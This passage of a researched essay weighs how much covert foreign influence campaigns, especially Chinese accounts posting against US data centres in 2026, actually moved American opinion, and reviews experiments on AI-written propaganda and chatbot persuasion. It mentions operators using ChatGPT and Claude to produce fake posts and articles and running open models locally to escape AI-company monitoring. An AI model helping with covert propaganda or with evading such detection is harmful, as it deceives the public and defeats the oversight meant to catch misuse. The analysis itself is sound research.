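According to Butler, a small part of the network on X attracted more engagement from apparently real users than the rest of the network did. These accounts posed as Americans, copied posts from real users and joined groups whose members follow each other.

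Low engagement also matters less if the aim is to drown out other people's posts. Warren, Linvill and colleagues argue in *The 5-year Spam* that this may often be the network's purpose. In the last two weeks of August 2022, a hashtag calling on Taiwan's leaders to surrender appeared on Twitter at least 69,803 times, or about 5,000 times a day. Warren and colleagues also cite a researcher who reported that the network had posted "Chinese transnational policing" so often that Twitter blocked the phrase, which stopped real users from discussing a report on the subject. To measure this effect, researchers would have to compare what people could find before and during the flood of posts.

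The network remains active. Google's bulletin for the second quarter of 2026 lists 9,173 channels from what appears to be the same network but gives no viewing figures.

### Reports on other networks

Western campaigns have done no better by these measures. In August 2022 Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice*, a study of pro-Western accounts that Twitter and Meta had removed. Over several years the accounts had praised the United States and criticised Russia, China and Iran, mainly to audiences in the Middle East and Central Asia. The average tweet received about half a like, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers.

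A report can also miss a lot. The study covered some of the Pentagon's accounts but did not reveal the anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines.

AI companies have reported similar results. In May 2024 OpenAI described five operations that had used its models and put none of them above Category Two. In 2026 it reported no significant breakout by Chinese accounts that had posted about data centres. OpenAI can see what operators ask its models to write but, unlike a social media company, it can't see who reads the text, so it has to search for the posts on other companies' platforms.

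### The campaign against Lynas

In 2022 Spamouflage turned its attention to a rare earths processing plant planned for Texas. Rare earths are metals used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China dominates their processing. Lynas, an Australian company and the largest producer outside China, agreed with the US Department of Defense in 2021 to build the plant, which would have reduced American dependence on China.

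The cybersecurity company Mandiant exposed the campaign on 29 June 2022 in *Pro-PRC DRAGONBRIDGE influence campaign targets Australian Rare Earths mining company*. Fake accounts, some posing as Texans, claimed that the plant would damage the environment and people's health. CyberScoop reported that they wrote mainly in English, with some posts in Chinese and a few in Malay. They also shared photographs of real protests against Lynas in Malaysia, where the company already had a plant. The Lowy Institute reports that the network had earlier tried to influence opinion in Malaysia too.

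The accounts called for protests in Texas, but none took place. They then posted unrelated photographs as if the protests had been a success, according to Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022). In June they also attacked Appia, a Canadian company, and USA Rare Earth, after both had announced new plans. Lynas and Appia didn't know about the campaign until Mandiant told them, so probably few people in Texas noticed it either.

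After the campaign, the US government raised its planned contribution from $120 million in 2022 to about $258 million in 2023, according to *Lynas signs updated contract with US govt for Texas facility*.

Lynas nevertheless seems to have abandoned the plant. In April 2025 it warned that treating the wastewater could raise costs, and in August it said construction might not go ahead. The Northern Miner's *Lynas flags Texas rare earths plant uncertainty* reports that the company did not have enough money to finish the project and was still negotiating with the Pentagon over the terms on which the government would buy the plant's output. In November its chairman told shareholders he did not expect the project to proceed, according to SMM's *Lynas' Texas Rare Earth Plant Plan Stalled Over Wastewater Permit Issues*.

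In March 2026 Lynas and the Pentagon replaced the original arrangement with a $96 million supply deal that does not depend on the Texas plant (Capital Brief, *Lynas Rare Earths signs $137m offtake floor price*). The company can supply American buyers from its plants in Malaysia and Australia.

The campaign's operators therefore seem to have got the cancellation they wanted, but three years late and for other reasons. Someone who knew only about the fake accounts and the cancelled plant could easily conclude that the accounts had caused the cancellation. The wastewater permit is the one plausible connection, since the posts were about pollution and residents can object to permits. Researchers could test this by checking the permit file for objections that repeated the accounts' claims or came from invented people. No one appears to have done this, but the known obstacles of water treatment,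 money and purchase terms are enough to explain the decision.

### Why the reports could mislead

Takedown reports cover only the campaigns that companies caught. Suppose 10 of 100 campaigns are persuasive, and companies catch 90% of the weak ones but only 30% of the persuasive ones. They would report 81 weak campaigns and 3 persuasive ones. Persuasive campaigns would make up less than 4% of the reported campaigns but 10% of all campaigns.

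Nobody knows what share of influence operations platforms detect. Skilled operators may be harder to catch, but a campaign that spreads widely gives more people a chance to notice something odd.

Companies also try to catch networks early. DiResta and colleagues credit Twitter with stopping the midterm networks before they gained significant reach. Low reach at the time of removal doesn't show how far a network would have spread if left alone. Research on takedowns can't settle this question. In *Measuring the Efficacy of Influence Operations Countermeasures*, Bateman, Hickok and colleagues (2021) report finding virtually no highly credible research on whether takedowns work in a review of 223 studies, most of them about fact-checking.

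Companies have reasons to make a campaign look large or small. A high number of removed accounts suggests that the company is vigilant, and a low number of views suggests that it acted in time. Security firms such as Mandiant sell protection against the threats they describe. These incentives can affect which networks and figures the companies publish, but they don't make the figures false.

Contractors have a stronger motive to exaggerate. In September 2024 several news organisations, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Delfi, reported on leaked files from the Social Design Agency. This Moscow company helped run Doppelganger, a campaign that published false articles on copies of real news sites such as *Der Spiegel*. The agency's staff claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. That figure does not show whether anyone read the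 comments.

Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files and argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the agency had exaggerated its influence to its clients in the Russian government. The agency's staff also collected Western news stories and official warnings about Doppelganger as evidence of success. A takedown report could therefore help a contractor keep its funding, even if the report describes a failure.

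### What researchers lost

For several years, outside researchers could check some of the companies' claims. DiResta, who worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that the observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, and that its researchers sometimes, but not always, confirmed a company's account of who was behind a network. The researchers could also follow a campaign across platforms. For example, Twitter's data on 10Votes81 covered only Twitter, but DiResta and colleagues found what appeared to be the same operators on TikTok and on Reddit, where they helped moderate a political forum.

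Elon Musk bought Twitter the day after it released the midterm data. Within months, Republicans in Congress were investigating contacts between platforms, researchers and officials as a form of censorship, a description that DiResta rejects. Twitter, which Musk renamed X, ended free access to its data in 2023. By early 2024 it had largely withdrawn from the system companies used to share information about such networks. The Stanford group found that dozens of accounts Meta had already identified as part of influence operations were still active on X, including 81 linked to China. Stanford then wound the group down, which DiResta attributes to political pressure. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, which many researchers had used to search public Facebook posts.

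These changes affect research on persuasion as well as detection. The main studies of the Internet Research Agency's tweets all depended on data Twitter provided about the agency's accounts. Without similar data, nobody outside X could repeat those studies for a current campaign. When X announced in 2026 that it had found Chinese accounts posting about data centres, it gave no engagement figures, and DiResta could not tell how many people the posts had reached.

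Since October 2025, European Union rules have allowed approved researchers to request internal data from the largest platforms, but only to study risks within the EU.

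## Chinese accounts and the American debate over AI data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, buildings full of computers that can use as much electricity as a city. In June and August 2026, OpenAI and X announced they had found fake accounts, probably operated from China, posting against data centres in the United States. X released too little data for outsiders to check its announcement properly, but one researcher recovered some of the posts. Americans turned sharply against data centres that year, and hundreds of local governments paused or restricted them.

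### Two groups of ChatGPT accounts

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. The users in both groups wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. They hid their location because OpenAI does not allow access from China.

OpenAI called the first group's campaign "Data Center Bandwagon". The company thinks the group's members were social media staff at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They asked ChatGPT for short English comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake then posted these on X, often with links to genuine news stories.

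Much of the material was about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power companies to have enough plants available in a future year. One request was for comic strips based on a report in a real regional newspaper about the auction's prices. The subject is obscure, and the hashtag #capacityauction probably attracted few readers.

The same users also asked ChatGPT for insults against Chinese dissidents abroad, some of which it refused to write. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and encouraged a former Chinese police officer to criticise the country on YouTube. One of their work reports described a plan to use believable everyday personas, backup accounts and paid advertisements on Facebook. OpenAI did not say how much of this plan they carried out.

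In the second group's campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", users asked ChatGPT for cartoons and comments that attacked US tariffs and accused the United States of trying to dominate technology. The campaign had little to do with data centres. The users told ChatGPT to draw President Trump but never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. The users' vocabulary resembled that of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for.

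Other X accounts that shared this group's posts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their personal data, so OpenAI was investigating a network that had attacked the company.

In its account of the second campaign, OpenAI put the activity in Category One, the lowest grade on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's content spreads. It concluded that neither campaign had gained much authentic engagement. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale and now works for OpenAI, told reporters that "the debate existed already", according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*. An OpenAI official added that the company had apparently not seen a China-linked operation use its models in this debate before.

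### X's 200 accounts and Linvill's 90 posts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted about American AI and energy policy in a way that X thought could manipulate the debate. These accounts claimed that data centres were raising household electricity prices and straining the grid. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* reproduces most of the statement.

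X did not name the accounts, explain why it linked them to China, or give figures for their views or engagement. It also did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had posted. The announcement received 3.2 million views, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

The researcher was Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who had earlier helped classify the Internet Research Agency's trolls. Clemson keeps data from accounts that X has since suspended. Linvill searched this archive for #capacityauction, a hashtag visible in X's screenshots, and found 90 posts, all from January 2026. He identified at least 59 of the accounts, none of which had received any engagement. He told Business Insider that "no real humans saw these posts about data centers".

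That is probably close to the truth, but people can see a post without reacting to it. If one viewer in 1,000 likes, shares or replies to a post, 3,000 total views would give the 90 posts about a 95% chance of getting at least one reaction. They got none, which suggests they had at most about 3,000 views in total, or 33 per post.

Linvill's search also covered only one hashtag and fewer than a third of the 200 accounts, and the others may have done better. In the networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 midterms, 16 accounts received most of the likes, so a sample of the weakest accounts could be misleading. X has the figures that would show whether likes were similarly concentrated here.

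Some of the posts in X's screenshots had already appeared in OpenAI's report. Linvill considers the two sets "very, very clearly connected", so the two announcements should not count as independent discoveries of separate campaigns. The posts that Linvill found were seven months old when X made its announcement.

Several of them linked to local news about an auction held by PJM, which runs the electricity grid in much of the eastern United States. The auction had reached its price cap of $333.44 per megawatt per day but secured less power than PJM wanted. TechSpot (2026) notes that other sources support the posts' claim about rising prices. Bloomberg found increases of up to 267% in areas near data centres, and Goldman Sachs put the national rise at 6.9% over the year to February 2026. Neither figure shows how much of the increase data centres caused. People worried about electricity bills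 could also have read the same argument in an ordinary newspaper.

### What Graphika and Alethea found

Graphika, which exposed the fake 5G experts in Belgium, identified 119 fake accounts on ten platforms that posted AI-generated messages about AI, data centres and technological competition with China. It linked them to Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network, according to Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026). This is evidence that the activity extended beyond X.

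Graphika had also been following the wider debate on several platforms for a year. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that in June its analyst Dina Sadek said "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation". Sadek named two exceptions to the lack of organised foreign activity: a network of accounts with AI-generated faces that occasionally mentioned US technology companies, and a group of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may have existed only to make money.

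Alethea, a Washington company that sells online threat monitoring, made a broader claim. Its *How State Actors and AI Slop Are Amplifying Data Center Revolt*, which *The New York Times* covered in July, describes activity by Russia, China and Iran between January and June 2026. An update, *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), reports roughly 700 mentions of data centres in the three countries' state media, or about four a day. The company stated that foreign governments "did not create this grievance".

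Most of this was open propaganda, and much of it was for audiences outside the United States. For example, about 46 Chinese state media articles presented China's own construction of computing facilities as a success.

The clearest covert operation that Alethea described targeted a data centre in Armenia. Storm-1516, a Russian operation, published a false article on an imitation of the technology site TechCrunch, predicting that a magnitude-7.4 earthquake would hit the data centre within 35 days. Alethea also mentioned a comic strip that Chinese accounts had made with ChatGPT to look like the work of a Maryland news outlet. The strip appears to be part of the campaign OpenAI had already reported, so the same few posts may have contributed to three announcements.

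*All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that very few of Alethea's examples involved fabrications for American audiences. Pro-Russian accounts reposted thermal images of data centres from the American broadcaster PBS, and Chinese outlets repeated reports by Reuters and *The New York Times* on electricity costs. Alethea did not dispute this, and said that foreign operators often see no need to invent anything.

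Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact". Yet the original version warned that the activity could lead to "stalled permits" and projects too unpopular to finish. It also asserted that a hundred AI-narrated videos shown in one postal area can move opinion, even if a single video cannot. Alethea cited no experiment or survey to support the claim about videos and gave no measurements for the prediction about permits. Its evidence concerns what foreign outlets and accounts published.

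### How far opinion moved

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans twice in 2026 about new data centres in their area. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% were opposed in the second survey, up 12 percentage points from the first. The interviews for the second survey took place between 16 June and 19 July, though news reports often date the result to August, when the centre published it. The margin of error was 3.5 points. If the first survey was about as precise, the true rise was probably between 7 and 17 points.

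Other pollsters who repeated their own questions also found large increases. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) describes four polls of registered voters for the climate news outlet Heatmap. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) covers a question about a data centre within three miles of people's homes.

| Poll | Earlier opposition | Later opposition |
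|---|---|---|
| Annenberg | 49%, February–March 2026 | 61%, June–July 2026 |
| Heatmap | 42%, August 2025; 51%, February 2026; about 70%, May 2026 | about 75%, August 2026 |
| POLITICO | 28%, January 2026 | 50%, October 2026 |

The percentages are not comparable between pollsters. Gallup found about seven in ten Americans opposed in early March, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), when Annenberg's figure was 49%. In Annenberg's second survey, a quarter of respondents said they neither supported nor opposed data centres, whereas almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side. For the same reason, the 57% in Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, from late November, does not show that opposition has fallen since the summer.

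The posts Linvill found are from January, before Annenberg's first survey. The 49% would already include any immediate effect they had, so that effect could not explain the rise to 61%. In Heatmap's polls, the largest increase, about 20 points, also came after the posts, between February and May. But foreign state media kept publishing on the subject during those months, and other covert accounts may have too.

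Annenberg found no statistically significant change since spring in the share of people who expected AI to harm the country, which was 39%, and support for more regulation was steady. Heavy users of AI were more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but were about as likely to oppose a local data centre. Americans seem to have become more worried about data centres without becoming more worried about AI.

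This fits the explanation that local concerns such as electricity bills, noise and water use drove opinion. It does not rule out a contribution from the Chinese accounts, because they also posted about electricity bills. A campaign that repeats existing complaints would probably move opinion in the same direction as the complaints do, and a national poll cannot separate the two effects.

### A generous upper estimate

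The polls cannot isolate the accounts' effect, so it is better to ask how large that effect could have been. As with vaccine posts, the effect depends on how many people saw the material and how much it persuaded them.

Suppose that each of X's 200 accounts made three posts about data centres, and that every post reached 1,000 different American adults, for a total of 600,000 people. If 5% of them became opponents, the accounts would have persuaded 30,000 people, or about 0.01% of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. The 12-point rise in Annenberg's surveys corresponds to about 32 million people, more than 1,000 times as many.

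Both main assumptions are generous. By the calculation above, the posts that Linvill recovered had at most about 33 viewers each, some of whom may have been other fake accounts. The 5% assumed for persuasion is more than three times the effect in Allen and colleagues' experiment, where the average debunked vaccine item lowered willingness to vaccinate by 1.5 points even though participants had to look at it.

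The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Viewers | People who changed their minds | Effect on national opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linvill's 90 posts, 33 viewers each, 5% persuaded | 3,000 | 150 | less than 0.0001 points |
| 200 accounts, 3 posts each, 1,000 viewers per post, 5% persuaded | 600,000 | 30,000 | 0.01 points |
| The same 600,000 viewers, all persuaded | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0.2 points |
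| All 200,000 accounts, 3 posts each, 33 viewers per post, 5% persuaded | 20 million | 1 million | 0.4 points |

The estimate depends most on the assumed number of accounts. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman who founded a group that promotes AI safeguards, told Deseret News that the number working against data centres was "probably 200,000", not 200. If each of those 200,000 accounts had made three posts, and each post had reached 1,000 viewers, the same arithmetic would give 600 million views and an effect of about 11 points, nearly the whole rise.

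But X reported that only 200 of the accounts had posted on the subject. A campaign with 600 million views would also average more than two views for every American adult, including the many who do not use X. Researchers who follow the debate would find a campaign of that size very hard to miss, and Linvill found no sign of one.

The estimated effect of 0.01 points is too small for any opinion poll to confirm. Even a randomised experiment would need more than 600 million participants to detect it reliably, over twice the number of adults in the United States. The case that these accounts had almost no effect therefore depends on how few people they could have reached.

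### What the estimate leaves out

The arithmetic covers only the accounts that X found, and there may be others. OpenAI can see only operators who use its models. It noted that a Chinese strategy for covert online work emphasises Chinese models run on operators' own computers, where OpenAI cannot monitor them. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* also describes Russian and Chinese operators adapting to avoid detection.

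Undetected networks would have to be very large or very persuasive to explain much of the change in opinion. A rise of one percentage point represents 2.7 million people. If 5% of viewers changed their minds, a campaign would need to reach 54 million adults to produce that rise, 90 times as many as in the generous estimate. A campaign might instead persuade fewer people through long conversations, which would be harder to notice, but nobody has reported one about data centres.

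The lack of evidence from other platforms is a larger gap. Facebook has hundreds of pages with names such as "Life in Texas" that post AI-generated images against data centres, according to 404 Media's *AI Grifters Are Making Anti-Data Center Slop With AI*. One common image shows a message against data centres mown into farmland, with the scenery adapted to each state. If 300 such pages each reached a different 100,000 American adults and persuaded 5% of them, they would shift national opinion by about 0.6 percentage points, far more than the X accounts would.

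Those figures are guesses, since nobody has published the pages' total audience. Many of the followers probably opposed data centres already. The pages seem to be businesses that post whatever earns advertising money, which would make them as much a result of public anger as a cause of it. Their administrators may mislead people about where they live, but that does not connect them to the Chinese government.

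State media could also have had some effect. If each of the 700 mentions that Alethea counted had reached 10,000 different American adults and persuaded 5% of them, opinion would have shifted by 0.13 percentage points. Those assumptions are generous, because the articles mostly repeated American news and some were in Chinese for readers in China. American readers had probably seen the original stories far more often than the foreign versions.

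A popular influencer's account could quickly give a campaign an audience that its own accounts lack. Graphika's *The #Americans*, a report from 30 October 2026 on accounts that posed as US voters before the midterms, describes one such account with more than 200,000 followers. It had covered Philippine culture before the operators bought, hijacked or otherwise took it over, so few of its followers were likely to be American voters. Most of the engagement came from the networks' own accounts, although one older account regularly attracted real users. Graphika's main findings concern divisive politics in general and include none specific to data centres.

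Foreign media can also take their messages from Americans. Alethea reported that the Russian broadcaster RT had shared clips of the American commentator Tucker Carlson warning that data centres would leave towns without power. Carlson's own audience could hear this directly from him.

An operation could write directly to the county boards that approve many data centres, and so would not need a mass audience. Letters from a few dozen invented residents might then matter, as in other public consultations. OpenAI, X, Graphika and Alethea reported no such letters, but their work mostly concerns social media, so they would probably have missed them.

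### Moratoriums, Texas and the November votes

TNW counted more than 500 data centre moratoriums in force or adopted around the country by August 2026, and protests had reached 42 states. New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. These decisions followed months of rising opposition, so foreign accounts could have affected policy indirectly if they had contributed much to that opposition.

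The Texas governor, Greg Abbott, a Republican, rejected this explanation for his decision. The day after X's announcement, he said on Fox News that he had acted after listening to constituents in the places where companies wanted to build. "None of that has anything to do with China," he said, though he agreed that China was trying to influence the debate. Abbott also said that proposed data centres would need five times the power the state could currently supply, and that developments would have to pass an audit first.

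Abbott's account is plausible without any Chinese influence, although a governor has an obvious reason to deny that foreign propaganda affected a decision and might not know if it had affected constituents. The demand for power was a practical problem that officials could check with the grid operator, and residents near a proposed site had their own reasons to object. X had not reported any posts about a particular project in Texas.

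Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, according to AP's *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026). The pause may continue after he leaves office, because Hinojosa wants a moratorium until the state legislature meets in January (Foxhall, *Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused*, 2026). Both candidates supported the policy, so it did not depend on whether one politician had believed a misleading post.

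On the same day, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres. According to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026), the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the council's decisions to make land available for data centres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. Lundry attributes the results mainly to concern about the cost of living.

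Most of the results were not close, although the electorates were small enough that persuading a few hundred people might have changed a close one. In the median measure, the winning side had about 77% of the vote, so foreign accounts could have decided the outcome only if they had won over more than a third of its voters. No evidence suggests an effect near that size. The places that held votes are not typical of the country, because residents or officials had to care enough to put the question on the ballot, but they are where opposition most directly affected what companies could build.

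### A real attempt and an interested source

Some people see the accounts as a serious attempt to slow American AI, and there is good evidence of an attempt. The users OpenAI banned posed as Americans, planned how to avoid detection, and seem to have worked for a contractor with government clients. China also has a motive, since its latest five-year plan treats AI as a strategic priority. OpenAI compared the false claims about ChatGPT users' data, posted by accounts connected to the second group, with Spamouflage's 2022 posts against Lynas.

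Delays to data centres could be costly. Republican leaders of a House committee cited an estimate that opposition had delayed or blocked about $45.8 billion of projects in Virginia alone, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. Groups that support the AI industry had already told reporters they were tracking large numbers of messages that they believed came from bots (Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026)). If a few cheap accounts could add even slightly to the opposition, a foreign government might consider them worth the money. But the $45.8 billion estimate covers the effect of all opponents together, and the accounts' share of it is unknown.

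Others point out that the companies making these claims need data centres. OpenAI trains and runs its models in them, and called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership in its report. Elon Musk, who owns X, also has AI companies that depend on data centres. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said every report he had seen on Chinese propaganda about data centres came from a large technology company with a "vested interest".

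Woolley's description does not fit Graphika or Alethea, although Alethea sells protection against the kind of threat it described. OpenAI would have had more to gain from reporting that Chinese accounts had turned Americans against data centres, so its finding that almost nobody responded is fairly credible. X's announcement is harder to assess because X did not say how many people saw the posts, the figure most likely to make the discovery seem unimportant.

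The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also used the episode. Its article *Texas governor rejects X's claim of Chinese influence in US data‑center debate* (2026) quoted Abbott's denial and Chinese analysts who accused Americans of blaming China for their own disagreements. The newspaper had reason to dismiss the evidence of covert accounts, just as technology companies had reason to publicise it.

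Jim Prosser, a communications consultant who used to work for Twitter, told Axios that if Abbott and Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, agree on something, it is "probably not a Chinese psyop". Agreement between the parties is weak evidence by itself, since a campaign about electricity bills could appeal to both. *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026) makes a stronger case by comparing the known foreign activity with the much larger amount of American news coverage and local organising. But Masley also reports that activist groups funded by a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party helped to block data centres in one or two places, alongside many angry residents. That would be a different route from fake accounts, and measuring its effect would require studying those local decisions separately.

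DiResta argues that X was right to act against the network even if the network had failed, because fake accounts can build an audience over time. She also asks whether the 200 accounts were a dedicated campaign against data centres or part of a much larger spam operation that had touched on the subject. X could answer this by releasing the accounts' posts with their view counts, as Twitter did for outside researchers in 2022.

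## Whether AI-written persuasion changes the estimates

Most of the studies that found no detectable effect from covert campaigns examined posts written by people. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency needed staff to write its tweets. Language models can now write posts, translate them and run the accounts, so a campaign today might succeed where the 2016 campaign apparently did not. To do so, it would have to produce more material, make each item more persuasive or get more people to see it.

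### What operators produce with AI

In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a Russian-linked campaign that switched to AI partway through. Its website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet, with invented journalists. Until September 2023, the operators copied articles, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and changed little except the name of the source. From 20 September, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with a slant they specified. The researchers could date the switch partly because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake.

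The researchers compared 22,889 articles that the site published before and after the switch, between April and November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the busier part of the earlier period, and the articles covered a wider range of topics. The operators could now rewrite neutral or Russian-language reports in the tone they wanted. They also had the model score articles for importance, probably to help choose what to republish.

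To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible either way. A sample of 880 could miss a modest difference. The researchers also cannot rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

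The extra articles mainly made DC Weekly look like a working newsroom. Its best-known success was one invented story, that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it.

Operators now use AI for much more than articles. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes nine operations that used its model, Claude, and grades them on the Breakout Scale. Four of them show the range:

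| Who ran it | What they used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for some 70 fake local news sites | Two |
| A technology company in Istanbul | Software to run about 1,000 fake X accounts and profile voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies | Two |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, fake personas and posts in several languages | Three |
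| A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts for a radio station, staff contracts and a system for scoring employees | Four |

The radio operation reached the highest category of the four because the station already had listeners. Most of the other content Anthropic found drew little or no authentic engagement. As in other takedown reports, engagement may have been low partly because the company acted early.

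No published accounts show what these operators saved, but the staffing figures give some idea. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the Internet Research Agency's output around the 2016 election at almost 1,000 items a week, from a team of about 400. That count must leave out most of the agency's tweets. Even so, the French agency produced its thousands of articles through one Claude account. An investigator at Alethea told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that lower costs were letting many more firms offer influence services.

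### Propaganda articles by an early model

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2021 experiment that tested whether AI could match human propagandists. The researchers took six articles from covert campaigns probably linked to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3 write new ones on the same subjects. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with each article's main claim.

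Of people who read no article, 24.4% agreed, compared with 43.5% of those who read a GPT-3 article and 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda. When a person improved the instructions and picked the best of three outputs, 52.7% of people who read the AI articles agreed, a higher share than for the original propaganda.

Increases of around 20 points are far larger than those from political ads, partly because participants judged a specific claim they had just read, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall. The comparison between AI-written articles and the propagandists' own is more useful. Articles from an early model were nearly as persuasive, so AI text would have been no more persuasive than the propagandists' unless someone edited and selected it.

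### Conversations with a chatbot

An AI account can also argue with people one at a time, which would be expensive for a campaign to do with paid staff. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for nine minutes on average, then rated the statement again.

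On average, the conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points. If the answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points, the average effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, ten times the average survey effect of the political ads in Hewitt and colleagues' archive.

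The conversation explains only part of this. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. People may also change their minds more easily about one policy than about which candidate to support.

Several things made the models more or less persuasive:

- **Facts and evidence.** Telling a model to concentrate on information raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values did worse than simply telling it to be persuasive.
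- **Training for persuasion.** The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several possible replies would persuade best. With its help, a small open model improved from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial one. Operators can run such a model on their own computers, where no AI company can ban them.
- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training added about 1.6 points.
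- **Personal information.** Tailoring the argument to the participant added only 0.4 points on average, so fears about AI that exploits personal data seem exaggerated, at least for this kind of conversation.

The more persuasive models also made more mistakes. Across all the conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. But telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making many claims quickly.

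A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

### Newer models against human experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human persuaders had cash incentives, and most could prepare in advance. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

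| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Speed and length explain much of the AI's lead. The AI wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

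This matters for covert campaigns, because an account that answers every message with 300 words in under a second doesn't look human. An operator who slows it down to avoid suspicion gives up most of the advantage. The slowed AI is still about as persuasive as an elite debater, and it remains valuable because it costs little and can hold thousands of conversations at once.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, between five and ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

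A separate experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither group was detectably more generous when the researchers offered another chance to donate.

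People may respond differently to arguments about AI regulation or data centres than to these British policy questions. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among people who knew more, which suggests that AI could do relatively well on technical subjects. But someone who lives near a proposed data centre can ask neighbours, attend a hearing and look at an electricity bill. A good test would randomly assign messages to residents near proposed sites, then ask for their views again several months later.

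### Why a paid conversation is a poor guide to reach

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2025 experiments they could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. This suggests the conversations were engaging once they had begun, but it doesn't show that people would start one with a stranger's account, or keep reading when they could scroll on. Hackenburg and colleagues call the difficulty of getting people to engage perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion.

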